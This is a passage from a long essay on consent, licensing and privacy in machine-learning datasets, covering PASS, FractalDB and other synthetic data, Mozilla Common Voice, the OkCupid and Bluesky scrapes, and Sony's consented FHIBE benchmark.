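| Allow at most 80 per photographer and draw a random sample | About 1.5 million |
| Remove pictures that human checkers flagged, remove duplicates and sample again | 1,440,191 |

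The CC BY filter excluded pictures with more restrictive licences, and the cap of 80 pictures per photographer prevented a few prolific photographers from dominating the dataset.

The face detector was set to flag anything with even a 2% estimated chance of being a face. Employees of an annotation company, paid one and a half times the minimum wage, then spent three weeks checking the remaining pictures. They looked for people, body parts, names, identity documents, signatures, licence plates, nudity and other disturbing content. They flagged about 2% of the pictures, mostly because of licence plates.

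Asano and colleagues checked two samples of 1,000 pictures and found two minor cases that the workers had missed. At that rate, about 1,400 pictures in the finished dataset would still contain something the workers should have flagged, though an estimate from two errors is very rough. The team passed its findings on to the workers so that they could improve, and promised to remove any people found later.

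The paper gives the size of PASS as both 1.28 million and 1.4 million pictures. The smaller figure is the size of ImageNet's training set, which the team wanted to match for fair comparisons. The datasheet says that the team sampled exactly that many pictures, but it also gives the total as 1.4 million, and the main text gives a precise count of 1,440,191. The team therefore seems to have aimed for 1.28 million pictures and ended up with 1.4 million.

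Although PASS leaves people out, the team still handled pictures of them. Its software had to analyse 10 million pictures to find the people, and the team kept a copy of all 17 million CC BY originals. Under data protection law, the team needed a legal basis for this work too, even though the people do not appear in the published dataset. The detection software had been trained on COCO, a dataset with many people in it.

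### What a model can learn without seeing people

PASS has no labels for a network to learn to predict, so the team used self-supervised learning, which needs only the pictures. The method they used most, MoCo-v2, makes two altered versions of each picture by cropping it, changing its colours, flipping it or blurring it. The network converts each version into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network so that the lists for two versions of the same picture are similar to each other and different from the lists for other pictures. The network therefore has to detect shapes and textures that survive the changes, and these are also useful for other tasks.

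Asano and colleagues pretrained one network on PASS, one on ImageNet and one on a version of ImageNet from which software had removed the people. They then compared the three:

| Test | ImageNet | ImageNet without people | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising scenes (Places) | 50.1 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Identifying plant specimens (Herbarium 2019) | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.5 |
| Recognising objects such as horses and trucks (CIFAR-10) | 91.6 | 90.7 | 81.0 |
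| Detecting people (COCO) | 55.5 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Matching pixels to points on the body (dense pose) | 65.0 | 64.8 | 64.9 |

The first three rows give the percentage of correct answers after the team trained only a final layer on top of the unchanged pretrained network. The last two rows give average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards correct detections and penalises false alarms, after the team trained the network further on pictures of people.

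PASS was better than ImageNet for scenes and plants, no worse for the two tasks about people and much worse for CIFAR-10. Removing people from ImageNet (middle column) lowered the CIFAR-10 score by 0.9 points, whereas switching to PASS lowered it by 10.6, which suggests that the missing people had little to do with the drop. All ten CIFAR-10 categories also appear in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on many similar objects.

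The team also built a version of PASS without filtering out people, who appeared in 57% of the pictures. Keeping them raised the score for scenes from 52.8 to 53.5 and lowered the score for plants from 46.5 to 45.3. For detecting people, the score rose only from 55.5 to 55.6. The clearest benefit was in learning common objects from four examples of each, where the score rose from 57.6 to 59.8. Pretraining took so much computing that the team ran it only once for each dataset, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

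These results are good evidence that pretraining of this kind hardly needs images of people. PASS may be able to do better than they show, because researchers had spent years tuning the methods on ImageNet. When Asano and colleagues changed one cropping setting, PASS scored better on almost every test.

### Where PASS falls short

PASS has no labels, so it cannot replace ImageNet for training or testing a classifier. Researchers still need labelled datasets for that, and those often show people. A network pretrained on PASS also did worse on a test of outlining objects of 1,203 types, many of them rare. It scored 16.6, compared with 18.9 for one pretrained on ImageNet with labels.

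A model also cannot learn about people from PASS. In the dense-pose experiment, the network learned about bodies in the second stage, from about 32,000 COCO pictures in which people appear 99,000 times. PASS therefore reduces the number of pictures of people that a developer needs, but tasks like this one still require some. The reduction is useful because a curator could more realistically ask for consent from the people in 32,000 pictures than from those in a million.

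The pictures in PASS come mostly from the United States, Europe and Japan, where Flickr had many users. Asano and colleagues suspect that tourists took many of the pictures of poorer countries and favoured stereotypical views. They warn against assuming that the dataset is unbiased just because it has no people in it.

Leaving people out of a dataset does not prevent anyone from using the resulting model on people. A company could pretrain a model on PASS, train it further on faces from another source and sell the model to the police.

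### Photographers' names and locations

The datasheet for PASS gives "No" as the answer to whether the dataset relates to people, and so skips the questions about identifying them. The pictures show almost no people, but the dataset does relate to the photographers. CC BY requires credit, so PASS includes the Flickr username of each picture's creator, along with the date of the picture. Some of the usernames credited in the paper look like full names. About 552,000 of the pictures also have coordinates.

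A Flickr username can be personal data, since it often leads to a page with other pictures and details. Combined with a date and coordinates, it can show where the photographer was on a particular day. Several pictures of the same garden may reveal a home address, even if nobody appears in them.

This does not make PASS unlawful, because its curators have a better claim to legitimate interests than LAION has. The photographers chose the licence, so they should expect to be credited.

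The coordinates are harder to justify, because CC BY does not require them and pretraining does not use them. The team used them to measure the geographic skew, but country names would have been enough for that. It had already discarded the tags and descriptions, which it did not need for training, and it could have discarded the coordinates too. Removing them would not have fully protected the photographers, because anyone could still look up the same pictures in YFCC100M.

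In the datasheet, the team asks users not to connect pictures with usernames, since this might identify people in the long term. But the team released PASS under CC BY, which contains no such condition. No ethics board had reviewed the project, and in reply to a datasheet question about whether it can guarantee GDPR compliance, the team says it cannot comment on legal issues.

### Pictures made from formulas

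Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, made the dataset FractalDB from fractals instead of photographs, so it has no photographers to credit either. Fractals are shapes that repeat similar patterns at different scales, as the leaves of a fern do.

To draw a fractal, the program uses between two and eight rules for moving a point. Each rule consists of six numbers, *a* to *f*, and moves the point (*x*, *y*) to a new position:

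(*ax* + *by* + *e*, *cx* + *dy* + *f*)

The program picks one of the rules at random, moves the point, draws a dot at the new position and repeats this about 200,000 times. The dots gradually form a shape. Because the numbers in the rules determine the shape, each set of rules can serve as a category. The team generated 1,000 sets at random, discarding those whose shapes did not fill enough of the picture, and made 1,000 pictures for each by varying the numbers. A larger version has 10,000 categories. No one has to label the pictures by hand, and the labels are always correct because each picture's category is the set of rules used to make it.

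A dataset of formula-made pictures avoids most of the questions about consent and licences. It has no data subjects, so there is nobody to withdraw from it. *MoireDB* (2025), which introduced a similar dataset of interference patterns, adds that such pictures are free of copyright, so companies can train commercial models on them.

Fractals were a surprisingly good substitute for photographs, though rarely an equal one. On CIFAR-100, a test with 100 categories of small pictures, a network pretrained on the larger FractalDB reached 77.3% accuracy, compared with 62.7% without pretraining and 84.6% after pretraining on ImageNet. Fractals were better than ImageNet for recognising handwritten characters (29.2% against 17.5%). But when Kataoka and colleagues then trained the network on all of ImageNet, starting with fractals made it less accurate (71.5%, against 76.1% without pretraining).

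Curators who generate pictures should also check the backgrounds they use. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses generated pictures of simple geometric shapes to test methods of explaining what a model has learned. Two of its three backgrounds are random noise, and the third consists of ImageNet photographs, some of which presumably show people.

### Formula-made data in 2025 and 2026

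Later datasets have narrowed the gap. According to *FDIF* (2026), a network pretrained on a newer fractal dataset reached 83.8% on ImageNet, close to the result with JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million real pictures. However, before the test the network had trained further on ImageNet, which includes many pictures of people.

Otake, Arakawa and colleagues (2026), in *FDSML*, changed the task. Their network sees three fractals and learns which of two has rules more like those of the third, which teaches it about degrees of similarity. In October 2026 they reported these results for a small network of a recent type:

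- On CIFAR-10 it reached 98.0%, compared with 97.9% after pretraining on ImageNet.
- On CIFAR-100 it reached 82.1%, compared with 85.7%.
- On a test with 102 kinds of flowers it reached 74.2%, compared with 93.7%.

The flower result shows that near parity on one popular test may not carry over to another. A larger network of an older type was also worse at finding pictures of the same model of car, with 78.4% against 87.7% for ImageNet. *Stylized Structural Patterns for Improved Neural Network Pre-training* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about synthetic datasets in general and found them especially weak for training models that generate images.

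Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) made it much easier to withdraw a photograph. In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, they trained a network only on abstract images from short graphics programs, then gave it a "visual memory", a store of labelled photographs. The system classifies a new picture by finding the most similar photographs in the store and taking a majority vote of their labels. If someone withdraws consent, the curator deletes their photograph from the store and the system stops using it at once, with no retraining. In most models, the photograph would already have influenced the training.

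This convenience comes with lower accuracy. The system classified 37.9% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, compared with 47.3% when the network had learned from photographs of places and 68.9% when it had learned from ImageNet itself. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe the gap with the places-trained network as less than 10%, which is true in percentage points, but the system gave about a fifth fewer correct answers. The curator still needs permission for the photographs in the store. Although the network had never trained on a face, it could match portraits of celebrities by appearance and expression, so this approach does not rule out surveillance either.

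Researchers are also extending formula-made data to specialised fields. *FDIF* uses it for three-dimensional medical scans, where real data is sensitive, and *How to Sample High Quality 3D Fractals for Action Recognition Pre-Training?* (2026) uses it for recognising actions in video. Others supplement real data with it. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) describes a short warm-up on generated data before a network starts training on photographs, and reports that the benefit lasts through the later training.

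People-free data has not replaced photographs in ordinary practice. Otake and colleagues write that modern computer vision still relies heavily on large datasets such as ImageNet, which they used as the standard to beat. For a developer who needs the most accurate model, the gap on tests such as the flowers is still a good reason to choose photographs. It is a weaker reason to choose photographs with people in them, because PASS lost little by leaving people out.

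### Synthetic faces

Images of fractals and landscapes are not enough for a developer whose product has to recognise faces, because the model has to be trained on faces at some stage. Synthetic faces seem to offer an alternative to photographs of real people. Software can generate realistic portraits of people who do not exist, so nobody has to sign a release.

Otake and colleagues point out, however, that modern image generators train on large collections of real pictures and may inherit their biases. If a company trains a generator on FFHQ, whose subjects never chose to be in it, and then produces a million synthetic faces, it has still used those people's portraits without their consent. Prabhu and Birhane are not entirely consistent on this point. They suggest generated images as a remedy, but in the same paper they compare art from models trained on unethical datasets to blood diamonds.

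How much this matters depends on what the people in the original pictures object to. Those who do not want strangers to see or identify them are better off if a curator publishes synthetic faces and keeps the real ones private. But generators sometimes reproduce their training pictures, as Carlini and colleagues found with Stable Diffusion, so the curator should compare the synthetic faces with the originals before release. Those who object to helping build face recognition at all gain nothing, because their portraits contribute to it either way.

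Similarly, under the GDPR, a synthetic face that resembles nobody in particular is not personal data, but the developer processed personal data to train the generator and needed a legal basis for doing so. A curator who describes a dataset as synthetic should therefore also say whose faces the generator was trained on and whether those people agreed.

Computer graphics can reduce the number of real people involved in a dataset. Kataoka and colleagues mention SURREAL, a dataset for estimating body poses that combines artificial bodies with recordings of real people's movements. Motion capture normally requires the cooperation of the person recorded, so the curator has a chance to ask for consent.

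## Common Voice and the OkCupid release: when the person described is also the author

People who record their own voices or write their own profiles are usually both the data subject and the copyright holder, so the question of whether a photographer can give permission for a friend does not arise. Volunteers record speech for the Mozilla Foundation's Common Voice collection and release their recordings under CC0. Users of the dating site OkCupid also wrote their own profiles, but in 2016 two researchers published the profiles of almost 70,000 users without asking them.

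### How volunteers give their voices

Mozilla started Common Voice in English in July 2017 and opened it to other languages a year later. Its reason, according to *Common Voice* (2019), was that for most languages the recordings needed to train speech software were extremely expensive or did not exist. By version 22 the collection had grown from 1,368 hours in 19 languages to 33,815 hours in 137, according to *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025). The Paris Peace Forum's *Mozilla Common Voice* (2025) reports 750,000 contributors and contrasts the project with datasets scraped from the internet without consent.

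In Common Voice, a volunteer reads a short sentence aloud, and other volunteers check that the recording matches the text. If two of them reject a clip, Mozilla still releases it in a separate part of the dataset. Because the sentences come from other people, the words reveal almost nothing about the speaker. This protection is weaker in Mozilla's newer collection of spontaneous speech, where speakers use their own words.

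Mozilla Common Voice tells volunteers on its website that developers can use the recordings to build "voice applications". It adds that companies own most voice datasets, and that these datasets underrepresent women, disabled people and speakers of languages other than English, among others. The explanation is mostly about software that understands speech and does not mention software that imitates a speaker.

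Each recording comes with a code for the speaker, along with their age, gender and accent if they chose to give them. These details identify hardly anyone in a large language, but some of the languages are small. The March 2026 release for Adyghe, a language of the north-west Caucasus, has 163 speakers, according to Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026). Only one of them chose the Jordanian variant, and only one gave their gender as male. Someone who knows the Adyghe speakers in Jordan might guess who chose the Jordanian variant without playing a clip. Since the code is the same on all of a speaker's clips, anyone who recognises the speaker in one clip can find the rest.

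### CC0 with conditions attached

Mozilla labels the Adyghe recordings CC0 but forbids users to identify the speakers or share the dataset elsewhere. These limits come from a contract between Mozilla and each person who downloads the data. CC0, unlike CC BY, imposes no conditions, so it does not stop Mozilla from adding them.

That contract became stricter in October 2025, when Mozilla made Common Voice available only through a new platform, the Mozilla Data Collective. Before then, developers could also get it from Hugging Face. According to the Mozilla Foundation, they now need an account and must accept new terms. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) compares with the CC0 text as follows:

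| What a developer wants to do | CC0 | Mozilla's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Train commercial speech recognition | Allowed | Allowed, within the law and the dataset's licence |
| Work out who a speaker is | No restriction | Forbidden |
| Put the recordings on another website | Allowed | One clause forbids it unless the licence permits it; another forbids it outright |
| Generate synthetic speech | Allowed | Allowed if it contains no personal data and the developer discloses that a machine made it |
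| Keep a copy after Mozilla closes the account | Allowed | Forbidden, "subject to" the dataset's licence |

The ban on identifying speakers is the clearest of these rules. The rules on copies are unclear because they partly defer to a licence that permits all copying. A developer could argue that CC0 overrides them, and Mozilla could answer that its additional terms apply alongside the licence. In any case, a contract binds only the people who accept it, so the new terms don't bind someone who gets the recordings from a friend or from a copy made years ago and never agreed to them.

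Mozilla also maintains that the recordings are not personal data. Mozilla Data Collective's *Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the released audio as "not reasonably linkable by a listener to any individual or device". This is doubtful, because friends and relatives easily recognise voices, and speaker-recognition software can compare a clip with a podcast or video in which the speaker gives their name. Under the GDPR, data can be personal even if it identifies someone only indirectly.

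Mozilla is more cautious about other people's datasets. Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025) require written approval for any dataset that could reasonably be used to create biometric identifiers, or that contains personal data about minors. Almost any collection of voice recordings could be used to make voiceprints. The Adyghe release also includes 12 speakers who gave their age as "teens", though some or all of them may be 18 or 19.

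If the recordings are personal data, European developers need a legal basis as well as CC0.

### Deleting a voice

Common Voice contributors can ask Mozilla to delete their recordings, but they must do so before deleting their accounts. In an undated help page, Mozilla explains that deleting an account leaves the recordings in the database without a link to the account, so it can no longer find them. Mozilla also lets people contribute without an account, and presumably cannot find their recordings either. It warns that it may not be able to honour every request because of "data integrity issues".

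Contributors have trouble even finding their own clips. In *How can i have my own voices?*, a post on Mozilla's forum, Ardin asked for a way to download only their own recordings. The reply was that Mozilla does not publish usernames with recordings, so contributors cannot pick out their own from the public release. A contributor in Europe could make a GDPR request instead. Leaving out usernames protects speakers from strangers, but it also makes them rely on Mozilla to find and remove their clips.

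Deleting clips from copies that other people already hold is harder. According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which lists open software and data projects, Mozilla keeps a record of downloaders to support the right to be forgotten and tries to reduce copying of the dataset. Mozilla could therefore tell downloaders which clips to delete.

Some curators pass deletions on. In *MCV_train_list_update* on Hugging Face, m-wosik removed entries from a derived dataset because the speakers had asked Common Voice to delete their clips. This is better than the Duke MTMC case, where users received no clear notice to stop using the data, but it depends on a maintainer who still watches for deletions. CC0 is irrevocable, so a speaker can't use copyright to force other curators to delete a clip, and deleting it does not change a model already trained on it. Data protection law may still give the speaker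 a claim, because CC0 waives only the rights that the law allows people to waive.

### Whether choosing CC0 is informed consent

Common Voice meets several conditions for informed consent that scraped datasets do not. Volunteers know that Mozilla is recording them and will publish the result. They agree to take part before any data is collected, and they can stop after one sentence. A recording captures no one else unless someone is talking nearby.

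The weak point is that Common Voice volunteers permit more uses than they are told about. The website mostly describes helping computers understand more kinds of speech, but CC0 permits any use and waives the speaker's publicity and privacy rights along with the copyright. That includes voice cloning, in which software learns to produce new sentences in a particular person's voice. The Adyghe speakers recorded an average of 32 minutes each, and current cloning software needs far less. Someone who read English sentences in 2017 to improve speech recognition had little reason to expect that a stranger could use the recordings to clone their voice.

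A reasonable counterargument is that Mozilla never promised that people would use the recordings only for speech recognition, and that a volunteer can knowingly donate a recording for any use. Nobody could have listed every future use in 2017, but an adult could still understand the most important fact about CC0, which is that anyone may do anything with the recording.

That defence works only if volunteers do understand it, and the phrase "donate your voice" does not make it obvious. Kyutai, a French AI laboratory, shows that a curator can be more explicit and still release the data openly. It asks people for recordings to improve its text-to-speech models and build a public dataset. Kyutai's *Privacy Policy* lists "synthetic recordings of your voice" among the data involved, names consent as the legal basis, and states that anyone on the internet may receive the public dataset. Its *Terms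 of Use* tell people who are uncomfortable with the privacy consequences not to contribute. Kyutai also lets people withdraw their consent to training and have the recording deleted, although it can hardly retrieve every public copy.

Agreeing to CC0 is therefore good evidence that contributors consented to publication and to the uses Mozilla described, but poor evidence that they consented to voice cloning, particularly if they contributed early. Mozilla's newer rule on synthetic speech helps a little, since a convincing imitation of an identifiable speaker could well count as personal data. A better remedy would be for Mozilla to ask the contributors it can still reach whether they accept voice cloning, and to release the recordings of those who refuse under different terms, though this could not affect copies already public.

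### Language communities and control

A volunteer can give up only their own rights, but a recording of a small language also affects its other speakers. A company that uses the recordings to build a product does not have to consult those speakers, pay them or even make the product available in their language.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings from Māori speakers to build its own speech recognition. It has objected to releasing such data openly, and kept control of the recordings, because it did not want outside companies to take them and sell the language back to the people who speak it. Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, is meant to ensure that Māori benefit from any use of the data.

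Some Common Voice communities also wanted more control. Mozilla acknowledged in its announcement, *Exciting news! Mozilla Data Collective*, that over eight years these communities had asked for ways to release datasets under licences other than CC0. When the Data Collective platform launched in November 2025, the Mozilla Foundation promised in *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025) that communities could set the terms of use and sell their data.

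A community on Mozilla Data Collective can open its dataset to everyone or only to certain kinds of user. It can ask for payment, recognition or something else in exchange, and manage the data through a co-operative or a trust. The platform lists more than 470 datasets. Several collections of Saraiki and Hazargi text have licences that forbid commercial use. A set of translations from Mada, a Cameroonian language, into French uses NOODL, a licence drafted in South Africa under which users in developing countries get easier terms and others are asked to share the benefits.

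These options are better than a choice between CC0 and nothing, but the community has to enforce the licence itself. Under the provider terms, Mozilla Data Collective has no obligation to check whether users obey a licence or to act against those who don't. A group of volunteer linguists is unlikely to sue a large technology company. The community also gives Mozilla an exclusive licence to host the dataset unless it opts out when uploading. Under the terms, Mozilla still did not handle payments two weeks after the launch announcement, so a community that wanted to charge had to collect the money itself.

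The provider must promise that it has every consent the law requires and that it treated contributors fairly. This promise resembles the warranty that Creative Commons dropped in 2004. However, the provider makes it to Mozilla, which disclaims responsibility to users for the datasets.

Openness still has advantages for small languages. Mozilla's *Sharing our Common Voices* reported that for some languages, a launch on Common Voice was the start of their presence on the internet. A company can afford to record its own English speakers, but a student writing software for Adyghe probably cannot pay for 87 hours of speech. Restrictions meant for a multinational can also deter that student, especially if each dataset has its own terms. Access conditions that distinguish between kinds of user seem the best compromise, provided somebody has time to review requests.

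Community control does not replace individual consent, either. A co-operative could vote to sell its recordings for voice cloning against the wishes of some of the people who made them. It would need those people's agreement as well as the vote.

### The OkCupid release

Emil Kirkegaard, a graduate student at Aarhus University in Denmark, and Julius Daugbjerg Bjerrekær used software to copy OkCupid profiles between November 2014 and March 2015. In May 2016 they posted the data on the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers share their work. *OkCupid Study Reveals the Perils of Big-Data Science* (Zimmer, 2016) describes a dataset containing usernames, ages, genders, locations, the kind of relationship or sex people were looking for, and answers to thousands of profile questions. The researchers had asked neither the users nor the company for permission, according to Privacy International's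 *Researchers release a dataset of 70,000 users' OkCupid profiles*.

They chose OkCupid because its users often answered hundreds of questions, which made the profiles unusually rich survey data. When someone on Twitter asked whether they had tried to anonymise the data, Kirkegaard replied, "No. Data is already public." In a draft paper, quoted by Fortune (2016), the pair argued that the release "merely presents it in a more useful form".

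The argument has some force. The researchers had not broken into anything, and the users had written their answers for strangers to read. Other scientists can check a finding only if they can see the data behind it. Research-ethics rules, at least in the United States, often exempt publicly available information.

But the profiles were less public than Kirkegaard suggested. The researcher Rasmus Munksgaard told Vice that reading them must have required logging in and accepting the site's terms. He also pointed out that users could not opt out. People who answer intimate questions on a dating site expect others looking for a partner to read their answers, but may not want an employer or a parent to see them. The "more useful form" was part of the harm, because a single file lets anyone search for a username or sort 70,000 people by their sexual preferences.

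Leaving out real names gave little protection, since many people use one username on several sites. Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in a tweet reproduced by Sophos that he could link more than 10,000 of the users to their real names with about 90% accuracy. This estimate was rough and untested, but if even a tenth of that number could be identified, strangers could look up the sexual histories of a thousand people by name.

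OkCupid called the release a "clear violation" of its terms and said it was exploring its legal options, according to HotHardware's *Big Data Researchers Post Personal Info Of 70,000 OkCupid Profiles*. The Open Science Framework took the data down after the company filed a copyright complaint, although the users had the strongest reason to object. European data protection law already restricted the processing of data about people's sex lives, so Vice was too confident when it wrote that the researchers had done nothing illegal.

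In *OKCupid data release fiasco*, Annette Markham (2016), a scholar of digital research methods, blamed more than the two researchers. She argued that people were applying outdated ideas about ethics and human subjects to data that is easy to obtain online, and called for a change in how researchers learn about ethics. Kirkegaard's reply to the question about anonymising fits that diagnosis, because he addressed whether he could get the data rather than what would happen to the people in it.

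### A million Bluesky posts

Daniel van Strien, a machine-learning librarian at Hugging Face, faced the same objection eight years later, though his intentions were better. On 26 November 2024 he published a million posts from the social network Bluesky, taken from its "firehose", a public stream of everything users post. Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) reports that he intended the dataset for machine-learning research and experiments with social media data. The dataset showed who had written each post and when.

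Van Strien had listed acceptable uses, such as studying conversations and content moderation. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* quotes the uses he ruled out, among them impersonating people and extracting personal information about them. Hundreds of users replied to complain that he had not asked them, which these rules did not address. He removed the dataset the next day. In an apology printed by 404 Media, he wrote that he had wanted to support the development of tools for Bluesky but had "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection".

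In *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, Yan says that the reaction included death threats and that the episode left people who work on AI feeling unwelcome on the network.

The removal also achieved very little. 404 Media reported that by 3 December other people had published several larger collections, including one of almost 300 million posts with the authors' names attached. The outcry may have provoked some of the new curators. Van Strien was the one who listened, so users were left with datasets whose makers were less likely to respond to them. As long as a network offers an open stream of every post, one curator's restraint cannot keep those posts out of training data.

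Unlike OkCupid users, Bluesky users write for a public that can read their posts without logging in, and most of those posts reveal nothing intimate. A person who posts a joke about the weather has a weaker claim to privacy than someone who answers a question about sex on a dating site. But neither has agreed to be included in a dataset, and posting in public does not place the text under a licence like CC0. Users normally keep the copyright in any post long enough to qualify for it.

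### What Twitter users knew and wanted

Angry replies come from the people who feel most strongly, so they are a poor guide to what users in general think. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 users of Twitter, a network known for being public. The users were 32 years old on average and fairly active, typically having posted about 2,000 tweets. Yet 62% said they did not know that researchers sometimes used their tweets, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2018).

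Fiesler and Proferes (2018), in *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, found that most of the Twitter users they surveyed thought researchers should not be able to use tweets without consent. But the users' views depended heavily on who was doing the research, how they carried it out and published it, and what it was about. Such views are hard to reconcile with treating a public post as general permission, or with CC0, which gives everyone the same permission for every use. They fit better with access conditions like those the Data Collective offers, or with a consent form that names the purpose.

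The survey had a small sample and was done before chatbots trained on web text became common. Its questions were also about academic research, and someone who is happy for a university to study their tweets about a football match may feel differently about a company training a commercial model on everything they have ever posted.

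## FHIBE: photographs collected with consent

In November 2025 Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a dataset of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries or areas. Sony's contractors had paid these people and collected their signed consent forms. Developers can use FHIBE to test whether image software works less well for some groups of people than for others.

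In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader describes a catch-22 in which developers need pictures of many kinds of people to check a model for bias, but the public collections mostly contain people who were never asked for consent. IBM had the same problem when it made Diversity in Faces, and it used photographs from Flickr. Nearly all the evidence about how Sony did better comes from Sony's own team, though they have published their costs and failures in unusual detail.

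### From invitation to upload

Sony recruited participants through data vendors, companies that run online platforms paying for small tasks, which invited people to submit photographs of themselves. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists what Sony required the invitations to include. They had to explain that the aim was to make AI fairer, that Sony would publish participants' pictures and details about them but not their names or email addresses, and how much participants could earn. They also had to warn that strangers might use the pictures for deepfakes, catfishing (posing as the participant online), or commercial and political purposes without permission.

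This is much franker than Common Voice's phrase "voice applications". Sony also told vendors not to reward participants for recruiting others and to limit help with sign-up to technical support, so that nobody would feel pressured or rushed while reading the form.

All the documents were in English, so participants first had to pass a language test. The vendor gave them three randomly chosen multiple-choice questions, and they had two attempts to get at least two right. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of choosing which of "unimportant", "important" and "trivial" is closest in meaning to "significant". If every question had three options, someone who guessed would have a 26% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 45% chance of passing within two. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a participant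 could follow a form about biometric data and international transfers.

The participant signs the consent form electronically and keeps a copy. By signing, she agrees to the publication of images of her face and body, including biometric information, for the stated purposes. She also accepts that Sony may send her data to the United States and other countries where the law may protect it less well than at home.

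If a participant's picture also shows her sister, the sister has to sign a consent form too. The copyright holder, who may be a friend who took the picture, signs a separate agreement. Under these rules, the photograph of two friends in the park would have needed consent from both friends and a copyright agreement from the photographer, and Sony would have erased the child behind them from the image.

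The woman may upload up to ten pictures, including old ones, as long as they are unedited and were taken with a digital camera or phone released in 2011 or later. She then reports her age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone, hair and other characteristics, along with the weather and setting in each picture. Her own descriptions make more accurate labels than a stranger's guesses, and providing them shows her what information Sony is collecting.

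### Ethics review

Before collection started in April 2023, Sony obtained approval from WCG, an outside ethics board. The review was probably voluntary, since Sony was spending its own money. Sony's lawyers and its AI ethics office also assessed the project.

The reviewers considered the risk minimal, and Hutiri and Hoag compare it to the risk of posting pictures on social media. That comparison slightly understates the risk, because a social media post doesn't usually come with a machine-readable list of the person's age, ancestry and skin tone. However, the participants knew about that list, unlike the people in MegaFace and CommonPool, who did not know about theirs.

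### Checking the forms and the pictures

| Stage | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Received from three vendors | 28,703 |
| Rejected for poor quality or for not following the instructions | 6,868 |
| Rejected because of problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 |
| Rejected because the person shown might not have submitted them | 3,848 |
| Released | 10,318 |

These rejections leave about 1,800 pictures unexplained. About 40 of them had minor errors or offensive content. Sony also removed pictures at random from over-represented groups, which probably accounts for most of the others.

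The third row is the most useful to other curators. Sony had vetted its vendors partly on their ability to collect consent, but a fifth of the pictures still came with faulty paperwork. A company that buys "consented" photographs without checking the forms is likely to have similar problems.

A signed form also fails to show consent if the person who signed it is not the person in the picture. Someone could download a stranger's photographs, submit them and collect the payment. Sony therefore ran an automated reverse image search and removed everything a participant had submitted if it found even one of their pictures online. This removed 321 pictures of 70 people. However, 62% of the search's matches were false alarms, often because two pictures showed the same landmark. Reviewers found many more suspicious pictures by looking for inconsistencies, such as a landmark in a different country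 from the one the participant had named.

After these removals, a specialist searched by hand for pictures of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people. The specialist found pictures of 14 of them online, or 3.5%, with a margin of error of 1.7 points, and Sony removed those people too. At that rate, searching for everyone else in the released dataset would have turned up about 55 more. The true number of impostors could be lower, because some of these people may have posted their own pictures, or higher, because the search would have missed a photograph that someone copied from a relative's phone.

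Xiang and colleagues suspect that their own ethical choices encouraged the fraud. Vendors paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave impostors a reason to submit pictures of them. The rejected pictures more often showed older people, and also people with lighter skin or with ancestry in Europe, the Americas or Oceania.

### Removing bystanders

About 10% of the pictures contained something Sony had to remove, such as a passer-by, a licence plate, a bank card or a switched-on phone screen. Annotators marked these areas, and software filled them with a generated background. Staff then checked every picture by eye. The team tested models on the pictures before and after this treatment and found no significant difference in four tasks, including detecting faces and estimating poses.

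Erasing bystanders is slower than blurring their faces but safer, because it also removes their clothes, tattoos and build. Sony did this with a version of Stable Diffusion, a tool that depended on LAION-5B's pictures of people who had never consented. This seems a good use of such a tool, but it shows how hard it is to keep a project entirely separate from scraped data.

### What users may do with the pictures

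Sony removed the hidden data that cameras write into picture files. It replaced exact locations with general places and exact dates with months. It published participants' height, weight, disability, pregnancy and country of residence only as overall statistics. The dataset still includes nationality and where each picture was taken, so withholding the country of residence hides very little for someone photographed at home.

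Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that they cannot guarantee anonymity. The faces are visible, and anyone with a face search service could look for the same woman elsewhere on the web. Users must agree not to do this, but Sony gave them access without vetting them, as soon as they had registered with an email address and accepted the terms.

The terms let people use FHIBE only to measure and reduce bias. Users may not share the pictures or use them to predict someone's race, religion or politics. They also may not use the pictures to evaluate tools for law enforcement, emotion recognition or certain other sensitive purposes. The Uyghur study showed that consent alone would not prevent such uses.

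Users also may not train models on FHIBE, except to develop tools for detecting or reducing bias. Xiang told AIhub that Sony did not want anyone to use the demographic labels to train race or gender classifiers. The ban also keeps test results reliable, because a model trained on the pictures would score too well on them. And it reduces the risk that an image generator will reproduce a participant's face.

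The terms are stricter than the original invitation, which told participants that their pictures would be used to "develop and evaluate" AI. Common Voice made the opposite mistake, with terms looser than what its participants were first told.

### How a participant withdraws

If the woman in Nairobi changes her mind, she can write to Sony without giving a reason. Sony verifies her identity, confirms the request and deletes some or all of her data, as she prefers. Sony has committed to handling such requests within 30 days. It then issues a new version of the dataset and, where it can, substitutes pictures of people who match her in pronouns, age group and ancestry. Registered users get an email telling them to delete the old version. She keeps her payment. Even without a request, Sony will not keep anyone's data for more than 20 years.

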